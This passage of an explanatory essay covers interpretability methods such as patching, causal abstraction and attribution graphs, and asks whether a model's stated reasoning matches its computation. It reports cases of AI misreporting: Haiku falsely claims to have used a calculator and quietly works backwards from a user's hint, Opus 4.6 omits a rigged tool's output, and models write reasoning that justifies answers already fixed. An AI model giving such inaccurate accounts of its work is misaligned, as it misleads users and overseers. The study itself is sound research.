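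Path patching can tell these routes apart by changing what one part of the network sends to another while leaving its other connections alone. The researcher could pass the higher income only to the part that works out affordability, or only to the part that guesses the neighbourhood. The results might look like this:

| Parts that receive the higher income | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | −2 |
| Affordability only | +2 |
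| Neighbourhood only | −1 |
| Both | +3 |

Here affordability accounts for 4 of the 5 points and is enough to reverse the refusal. The bank's explanation is mostly right, though it leaves out a route that a regulator would want to know about. In a real network, the separate effects often don't add up to the total, because the routes interact.

Large networks have too many connections to test by hand. One automatic method, ACDC, works backwards from the output, patching each connection in turn and dropping those whose effect is below a chosen threshold. Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses derivatives to estimate every connection's effect from two forward passes and one backward pass. These estimates can be poor when effects are irregular or depend on each other, so anyone relying on a particular connection should patch it to measure its effect directly.

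### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction tests a complete account of how a network reaches its answer. The researcher writes the account as a simple algorithm, matches each variable to part of the network, and checks whether intervening on a variable has the same effects as intervening on the matching part.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, and that a particular group of neurons holds *S*. The test has four steps:

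1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). According to the algorithm, *S* is 3 and the output is 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6). Now *S* is 9 and the output is 15.
3. Work out what the algorithm would give for the first input if *S* came from the second. The answer is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations of the chosen neurons with those from the second run. If they hold *S*, the output should be 12.

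Geiger and colleagues call step 4 an interchange intervention. Neither normal run gives 12, so the network can't produce it by repeating an earlier answer.

One successful swap isn't enough, though. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is exactly 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so the output would also be 12 if the neurons held *b* + *c* or *a* + *c*. Taking the activations from a run on (4, 8, 1) instead separates all the possibilities:

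| What the neurons hold | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 8, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 15 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 10 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 7 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 13 |
| *a* only | 9 | 9 |
| *b* only | 9 | 12 |
| *c* only | 9 | 4 |
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

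IIA = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps)

If the model's output matches the predicted output in 930 of 1,000 swaps, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 93%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

The choice of pairs can inflate the score. Suppose an algorithm for lending decisions predicts that 80% of the swaps will leave the decision unchanged. Neurons that have no effect on the decision would then score 80%, provided the algorithm predicts the model's ordinary decisions correctly. Geiger and colleagues avoided this by calculating success rates only from swaps that changed the answer.

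Researchers tried the swapping method on networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". A network built on the language model BERT got 88.5% of the test cases right, and an older design got 46.3%. The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and then combines the results. For each comparison, the researchers took 1,000 examples, tried swaps for all million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap worked. These groups were much larger for the BERT network. Swaps worked in only a few places in that network, whereas probes had found the same information in almost every location tested.

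A network may also store a variable across many neurons that each help store other variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* presents a method that learns which combination of neurons to swap. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory, in which researchers translate the activations into new coordinates, make the swap there, and translate back. The translation must stay simple, because a sufficiently flexible one can match an algorithm to a network that has learned nothing.

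### What a score of 70% means

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied the three-number test to a real language model in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. Swaps showed that the model held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and held only their total by layer 11. Between those layers, every informative hypothesis was partly right. The hypothesis based on the sum of the first two numbers did better than those based on the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the first number is already available when it reaches the second.

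Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that passes 70% of swaps is a roughly correct description or a thoroughly misleading one that often gives the right answer. They let different algorithms describe different inputs, and leave the remaining inputs to a trivial algorithm that "computes the total" with no account of how. Because the trivial algorithm is always faithful but uninformative, they also report a hypothesis's strength, the proportion of inputs it explains without the trivial algorithm.

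On a second task, evaluating short logical formulas, no single algorithm explained more than about half the inputs when every swap had to succeed, but one combination of algorithms explained 88%. Some of that improvement comes from having more than one algorithm to choose from, because the method assigns inputs to algorithms according to which swaps succeeded.

For a refused applicant, the high score matters less than whether she is among the inputs it covers.

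### Changes that should make no difference

Causal scrubbing tests whether changes that should be irrelevant under a hypothesis leave a model's output the same. If some neurons in a model that computes *a* + *b* + *c* hold only *a* + *b*, then replacing their activations with those from any other run with the same *a* + *b* shouldn't change the output. During a run on (1, 2, 3), for example, a researcher could copy in their activations from a run on (0, 3, 8), since 1 + 2 and 0 + 3 both equal 3. The output should still be 6. If the neurons really held *b* + *c*, the output would be 1 + 11 = 12.

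Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats every hypothesis about a network's mechanism as a claim about which activations can be swapped between runs without affecting behaviour. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take activations from any run. The researchers make all the permitted swaps together and measure how much of the model's performance remains. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, wanted to quantify how well an interpretation explains a behaviour, a question they thought the field had neglected. Redwood Research used the method on a small language model that continues repeated patterns and on another model that checks whether brackets balance.

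Scrubbing is good at exposing hypotheses that leave out something the network needs, but it cannot detect when a hypothesis includes too much. For example, the hypothesis that the whole network matters always passes, because under it no swaps are allowed. To address this, researchers can penalise larger explanations or combine scrubbing with swaps that should change the output in a specific way.

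### When nobody knows what to look for

All these tests need a hypothesis first. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* warns that researchers who test the wrong matches between variables and neurons may miss a structure that is there. Looking at individual neurons seldom helps, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Researchers can use sparse features to find candidates to test. They train a second network to rewrite the model's activations using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature that responds to mentions of Texas, for example, is easier to interpret than a neuron that responds to Texas and several unrelated things.

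Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used such features to build a replacement model. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and usually a part that processes the information at each position. The replacement model keeps the attention part and imitates the processing part with features. Training minimises

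(actual output − imitated output)² + a penalty for active features

summed over the layers. The version for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token.

The imitation often differs from the original. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of the test prompts, which excluded cases where the original was wrong or very confident. So for each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between the real and imitated values. If the real value is 10 and the features produce 8, an "error node" adds the missing 2. They also reuse the attention patterns from the original run.

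The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The correction would guarantee this match however bad the features were, so the match is no evidence that the replacement works the same way as the original.

An attribution graph shows how the parts of the corrected replacement influence each other on one prompt. The influence of a feature *s* on a later feature *t* is

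influence = (activity of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

and all the influences on *t* add up to its input. Suppose a feature for "can't afford the loan" receives 2 × 1.5 = 3 from a low-income feature, 1 × 1 = 1 from a feature for large repayments, and 1 from an error node. Its input is 5, and a fifth of that has no interpretation. In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues present, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through features. The rest came from error nodes.

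Full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less influential ones. With their usual settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graphs also leave out why the model moved information from one place to another. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer "B" to the text around option B, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

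*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) therefore treats the graphs as hypotheses to test in the original model. The researchers suppress a group of features, or insert another, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The predictions are more accurate across fewer layers. Across pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence in the graph and the effect of ablating the earlier feature on the later one. When they made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers. A graph is therefore better evidence for a single link than for a long chain of links, and each link that an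 explanation relies on needs to be tested with its own intervention.

### From a sentence to an experiment

Before these methods can test a claim such as "refused because income was low", someone has to translate it into variables, places in the network and predictions. Several of those choices require judgement.

| Part of the explanation | What an experiment can settle | What a person has to choose |
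|---|---|---|
| "Income was low" | Whether some activation changes with income when the rest of the application stays the same | What "low" means, and where in the network to look |
| "Refused because" | Whether replacing that activation with one from a higher earner reverses the refusal | Which higher earner to use, and how big a change in the score counts if the decision stays the same |
| The implied route, that she couldn't afford the repayments | Whether the effect remains when the researcher holds other routes fixed | Which other routes to check |

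A "low" income could mean "below 40,000" or "too low for these repayments", and a model may well represent both. To find out which one an activation represents, a researcher could take it from the run for an applicant who earns 30,000 and wants a loan with tiny repayments, so that her income is low only in the first sense. The researcher then copies the activation into the run for an applicant whom the model comfortably approved. The second applicant's score should fall if the activation represents "below 40,000" and that lowers the model's scores, but should stay about the same if it represents "too low for these repayments".

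*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that every claim should match the evidence for it. A correlation between activations and refusals supports the claim that those activations predict refusals. An intervention supports the claim that changing the activations changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the activations are the only mechanism or that the result will carry over to new cases. Claims about what would have happened in a single case need still stronger evidence, and the paper considers them largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data.

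That seems too pessimistic about the numbers in a network but roughly right about what they mean. If a model has no randomness, a researcher can rerun the applicant's own case with one activation changed and see directly whether the model would have approved her. It is much harder to show that the change amounted to a higher income and nothing else.

Looking inside the model isn't always the best way to test a claim. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Changing the income on the form is the simplest way to find out whether income mattered at all. The bank needs the internal methods only for the claim about affordability.

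Even specialists can get a label wrong. In their work on addition, Ameisen and colleagues took one of Haiku's features to mean "the sum ends in 5", based on the text in which it was active. They discovered the mistake by plotting the feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, which showed that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A researcher who labels a feature "low income" can run a similar test on invented applications, varying income and repayments over a grid. It's hard to see which inputs the researcher would vary to test a label such as "seems unreliable".

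## What has been found when stated reasoning was compared with the computation?

Researchers have traced a handful of computations closely enough to compare them with the model's written account of its reasoning. Some of these accounts were false, and at least one was largely right. Nobody yet has a reliable figure for how often a model's stated reasons match its computation. Most of the traced cases come from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

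### Adding 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answers 95. The attribution graph for this answer shows two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum, with a feature for adding roughly 36 to roughly 60 leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other uses only the last digits, adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists a third route in the same computation, which gives the last two digits as 95, so the two-route description is a simplification.

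Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also made a graph for the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so Haiku hadn't switched to the school method. It did combine the 6 and the 9, as it said, but it got the tens digit from an estimate of the sum's size, not from a carried 1.

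The researchers tested the last-digit feature by changing it in a different text, a citation of volume 36 of a journal. Haiku predicts the year of publication by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature is labeled correctly and that Haiku also uses it outside arithmetic exercises.

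Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku's explanation differs from its computation because it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped its method of adding without anyone describing that method. Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 is false, although a person might also answer "how did you get that?" with the method they learned at school.

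### A root, a guess and a hint

Haiku explained its addition after answering. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three of its chains of thought.

In the first, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The graph traces its result to features that compute the square root of 64, so the written step matches a step in the model's computation. When the researchers varied the answer that the user suggested, Haiku did some second-guessing but found the root to be 8 every time and always ended with the correct answer.

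The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator and gave a number. It had no calculator, so that statement is false whatever the graph shows. The graph shows no sign of any other calculation either, which suggests a guess, but this is weak evidence because the graph misses part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues note that Haiku may have favoured likely digits, since the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

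In the third case, the user asked for the same cosine but claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph shows it dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", one group at a time, the response moved away from 0.8. When they varied the hint, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested.

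Varying the hint shows only that the hint mattered. The graph and the suppression experiments also show that Haiku worked backwards from the hint by division and wrote the result as if it had worked forwards. This mismatch is therefore the best supported of the three. The graph doesn't explain why Haiku used the hint at all, because it was built with the model's attention patterns held fixed. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear idea of what they would find, which an auditor usually wouldn't have.

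### Accounts that fit, or might

Traced computations can also support what a model writes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the case of a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Its answer was visual disturbances, and its stated reason was that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but the graph runs from the patient's condition through features for preeclampsia to the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that the model had also represented.

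Haiku wrote this explanation after giving its answer, and it correctly named a step that had produced the answer. So a model's explanation of its own answer can match the computation, but this case doesn't show whether Haiku drew on the earlier step or worked out the likely diagnosis again.

The comparison was inconclusive in another medical case. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku chose to ask about chest pain, and wrote that this could indicate a life-threatening heart condition. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the graph whether the danger had influenced the choice, or whether Haiku had compared how likely chest pain was under the different diagnoses.

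### The tool that returned 492

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, an automated audit found that the model sometimes ignored tool outputs that were wrong or surprising. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines one example, in which a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The model's instructions described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but also told it to report results accurately. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492.

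The researchers first used an activation verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its descriptions suggested that Opus had computed 491 before calling the tool. The researchers then made an attribution graph, which showed that features for "ends in 91" were already active while Opus was processing the problem. Opus's final answer drew on both 491 and the tool's 492, but more strongly on 491.

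The number in the reply was right, but anyone who had asked for a tool's result would assume that it came from the tool. The graph is good evidence that it did not. An intervention would give stronger evidence. Researchers could replace the early "ends in 91" features with features for another number and check whether the reported answer changes to match.

Some of the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reject the reading that Opus planned to mislead the user, because these descriptions appeared only at the misreported number, not before it. They think the model was registering the discrepancy. Their reading seems more likely, but it relies on a verbalizer that often gets details wrong. The evidence about where 491 came from is much stronger than the evidence about any motive.

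### What a traced case can establish

Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs. When an intervention succeeds in a traced case, it verifies that a particular step affected a particular output, so it can confirm or refute an explanation that mentions that step. It doesn't show how often the same thing happens.

These examples can't show how often a model's account of its reasoning is false, because Lindsey and colleagues chose them from the roughly one quarter of prompts that their graphs explained well. Suppose researchers try 40 prompts, understand 10, and find that the model's account is false in 3 of those. The number of false accounts among all 40 could be anywhere from 3 to 33. There is also no reason to think the prompts they understood are typical, since simple computations may be both easier to trace and easier for the model to describe correctly.

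The researchers estimate that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs leave out the causes of attention and features that matter because they are inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default. Features for a famous name such as Michael Jordan suppress them, which is part of why Haiku answers, but a graph of active features doesn't include the suppressed ones.

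Some interventions also provide stronger evidence than others. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. But their technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some of the predicted effects before that layer will appear. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's output. They also warn that failing to find worrying reasoning would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

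### Studies of many explanations

To estimate how often stated reasoning matches the computation, researchers would have to compare many explanations with the computations behind them, including computations that are hard to trace. Several studies have tried this on a larger scale, mostly with small models.

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, used questions with one hidden step. To complete "the country of origin of the movie maker that directed the movie Persona is", a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer "Sweden". The researchers asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, to answer and then justify the answer. They also had each model describe its activations at the end of the film's name, once for each of seven early layers. They counted an explanation as faithful if the intermediate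 answer it named, such as Bergman, appeared in at least one of the seven descriptions.

By this measure, only about 23% of the explanations were faithful in either model. Bhan and colleagues also report that, among correct answers, roughly 40% came with an explanation that named the right link but wasn't faithful. They compare the models in these cases to parrots that repeat the expected explanation. But this figure conflicts with their other results:

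| Share of correct answers | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation names the right link | 91.3% | 57.3% |
| It names the right link and is faithful | 18.7% | 28.5% |
| It names the right link but is unfaithful, as reported | 37.9% | 40.4% |
| The same share, found by subtracting the second row from the first | 72.6% | 28.8% |

A larger problem is that the measure can't establish whether the model used a step. If Bergman is missing from the descriptions, the model may not have used that step, or the method may have failed to find it. Finding Bergman there doesn't show that the model used it either. Bhan and colleagues acknowledge that they may have looked at too small a part of the network, and they describe their method as a test of consistency.

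Lindsey and colleagues used an intervention to test a similar question. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they replaced Haiku's Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento", so the hidden step of identifying the state did affect the answer. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Haiku was using both the two-step route and a shortcut, so neither "faithful" nor "unfaithful" fully describes the result.

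Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built an automatic detector of unfaithful reasoning for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For each sentence of reasoning, the detector traces a small circuit from a few important words and measures how much the circuit differs from a numerical summary of the sentence. Its verdicts matched human labels in 69% to 78% of cases across four sets of questions. A language model that judged the text alone matched them in 53% to 74%.

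This suggests that circuits contain some useful information, but not that the detector recognises the real grounds. It was trained on labels from people who looked for signs such as reasoning that seems to justify a predetermined answer. A high score therefore means that its output matches human judgements, and Jacovi and Goldberg ruled out such agreement as a test of faithfulness. The summary of each sentence also comes from Llama's own activations, so the detector never checks what the sentence claims. The detector also transferred poorly between mathematics and other subjects.

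Mahale (2026), in *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, generated explanations from the model's circuit instead of asking the model for its own. The test used 50 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Activation patching identified six attention heads, the units that make up a Transformer's attention layers. Together they accounted for 61.4% of the model's preference for the right name.

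The explanations cited these heads, and Mahale reports that they were fully sufficient for the prediction. But removing them reduced the preference by only 22%, which Mahale attributes to backup mechanisms. Removing six randomly chosen heads reduced it even more, by 28.8%. On the score that combines both measures, the cited heads got 36.0% and the random ones 35.6%. So these tests provide almost no evidence that the explanations identified the right heads. The model's confidence also had essentially no correlation with how much the cited heads mattered.

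In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran two small models on up to 1,000 pairs of prompts for school mathematics problems, where one prompt in each pair included worked examples. Moving features from the runs with examples into the runs without them made the correct answer more likely in the larger model (2.8 billion parameters), but not reliably in the smaller one. Randomly chosen features often helped more than those that differed most between the two runs. The experiment never compares a written step with a computed one, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that chain of thought makes reasoning more faithful in large enough models. It shows only that the worked examples put the larger model into a more useful internal state.

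### Larger models that decide early

Work on larger models has mostly addressed the narrower question of whether a model already has its answer while it is still writing as if undecided. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They tried to predict each model's final answer partway through its reasoning in three ways: with a probe on its activations, by making it answer immediately, and by having another language model read the text so far.

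On fairly easy general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer long before the reader could. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. In one of them, DeepSeek wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction never changed. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually. For DeepSeek, the probe and the reader improved at almost the same rate, as we would expect if the model was using the written reasoning to reach its answer.

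A probe that seems to detect a model's decision may instead be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) showed this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. They looked at 353 places where the model was about to mention a wrong option and hadn't yet named the right one. A probe trained to predict the next option mentioned was right 96.6% of the time. One trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, little better than the 18.6% expected by chance.

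This objection doesn't seem to overturn the result for easy questions. When Han and colleagues tested another model on general-knowledge questions, a probe that read all the reasoning so far detected the final answer more strongly than the answer mentioned next. The forced answers in Boppana and colleagues' study also don't depend on a probe. But even a perfect probe would show only when the model settled on an answer, not the grounds for that answer or whether the written reasoning described them correctly.

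Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models deciding whether to use a tool. They could sometimes predict the choice before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the model's activations towards the opposite choice, the decision reversed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often wrote reasoning that justified the new choice.

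The models wrote justifications for a choice that someone else had imposed on them, like the people who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen. Steering can't show how often models do this when no one interferes with their choices.

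## When can an experiment inside the model still give the wrong grounds?

An experiment inside a model can change the output exactly as predicted and still point to the wrong grounds. The edit may have worked through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, or several incompatible explanations may have predicted the same result. Sometimes almost any edit of the same size would have had the same effect. Controls can catch many of these errors, but they are much better at confirming that something played a part in a decision than at ruling it out.

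### A patch that opens an unused route

In activation patching, researchers often copy only the part of an activation that lies along one direction, because networks tend to spread a concept over many neurons. If *a* and *b* are the activations in two runs and *v* is a direction of length 1, patching from the first run into the second gives

*b* + (*a* · *v* − *b* · *v*) *v*

Suppose one component of a lending model holds two numbers. The first is 1 for high-income applicants and −1 for low-income applicants, but no later step uses it. The second, which the component adds to the score, is 0 for every applicant. The component therefore contributes nothing to anyone's score, and the model must handle income elsewhere.

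A researcher now patches from a high earner's run, where the activation is (1, 0), into a low earner's run, where it is (−1, 0), along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The two activations measure 1/√2 and −1/√2 along this direction. The difference is √2, and √2 times the direction is (1, 1), so the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch takes the difference between the applicants from the first number, which nothing reads, and moves part of it into the second, which the model wasn't using. This raises the component's output from 0 to 1, making the component appear to have been carrying the applicant's income to the score even though it wasn't. Patching either number separately, or copying the whole activation, would leave the output at 0.

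Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this effect an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found it in GPT-2 small. The model had to finish sentences that name Mary and John and then say that John gave something to someone. The right answer was "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses the position of the repeated name, and that the processing part of one later layer contributes almost nothing to this. An automatic search there still found a direction that seemed to carry the name's position. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average.

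Removing the part of the direction that later steps can't read cut the effect to 13.5%. Patching the whole layer strengthened the preference for the right name by 8%. Makelov and colleagues then tried a direction in the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Patching this direction reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the unread part. This second direction is much better evidence of where the model stores the name's position.

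Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with facts. They could make a larger version of GPT-2 give the wrong location for a landmark by patching a single direction, but the effect disappeared when they removed the unread part of that direction. They also showed that a well-known method for editing facts can work in nearly the same way, so a successful edit in a layer is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

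### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these cases as discoveries about how networks distribute information, and argue that the test for illusions also classifies good explanations as illusions.

Their example is a tiny network that copies a number *x* to its output. It holds three hidden numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third number seems to carry *x* to the output. Suppose *x* is 1 in one run and 5 in another. Patching from the second run into the first along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the first run's hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the third number.

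Wu and colleagues apply the test to the direction (0, 0, 1), which Makelov and colleagues treat as genuine. Only part of this direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), affects the output. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction loses 80% of its effect and looks like an illusion.

This calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than length 1, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it. Rescaling weakens Wu and colleagues' case, although they say it would strengthen it. With rescaling, the patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, and the genuine direction passes. The supposedly illusory direction now passes too, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction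 is artificial here, since a change of coordinates swaps the directions' roles.

The distinction is less arbitrary in a real language model, which has separate layers and attention heads. The layer might contain two real effects that normally cancel each other out, and the patch might have disturbed only one. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because they found illusory directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

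Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the preference by almost half is important. Wu and colleagues have a better objection to the experiments on facts, where the experimenters found and tested each direction using the same single pair of facts, so the direction may amount to "give the other answer".

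To find the grounds of a decision, a researcher needs to know whether the route carried anything in the original run. The second number in the lending example was 0 for both applicants, so it can't explain why the model scored them differently. A researcher can check for this problem by patching the whole component, removing the unread part of the direction, and checking whether the patched activation resembles any that ordinary applications produce. In the lending example, (0, 1) fails this last check because no applicant produces it.

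### Several explanations that pass

Even when a patch uses the model's normal route, more than one account of that route may fit the results equally well. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether the available evidence singles out one explanation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Different algorithms can compute this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

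The researchers first looked for circuits that could do the task with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 circuits with 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches in which every swap of activations had the predicted effect, including at least one for each algorithm.

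When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had only one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but didn't remove the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

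These totals exaggerate the problem for someone who wants to know the grounds of a decision. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but an applicant refused a loan has no reason to care which neurons compared her income with the repayments. It is more serious that two different algorithms both matched perfectly, because their steps differ. We don't know whether large language models have this problem to the same degree, since nobody can list all their circuits.

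One reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't identify a unique explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. Another reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets us predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reply may satisfy an engineer who wants to fix a model, but a lender that has to report the factors it actually considered can't choose whichever explanation is convenient.

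The lender may not need a unique explanation of the whole computation. Joshi and colleagues define a quantity as identifiable if it is the same in every explanation consistent with the evidence. If all of these explanations include a comparison of income with repayments, the lender can report that comparison even though they disagree about other steps. The lender needs another experiment if only half of them include it.

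### When the translation does the work

To test a causal abstraction, researchers often translate the network's activations into new coordinates first. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the translation can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm that solves a task passes as a description of any network that solves it. Their proof makes five assumptions:

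1. Someone could number the possible inputs one by one, as with pieces of text.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. For each possible output, every layer has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the translation identify the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables from it. The third lets it map a swap to an activation that gives the output the algorithm predicts. A network that checks whether a number is even by its last digit could then pass as one that halves the number, because the translation would be doing the halving.

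Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a task like the one with Mary and John. The algorithm they tested first works out the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a flexible translation, interventions on the models matched the algorithm essentially 100% of the time, even in untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

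One remedy is to restrict the translation. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations and reflections of the activations, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it improved roughly as the model got better at the task. But there is good evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways, which a restricted translation would miss, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Still, a fully trained network needed a simpler translation than an untrained one, so researchers can learn something by comparing how complex a translation each needs.

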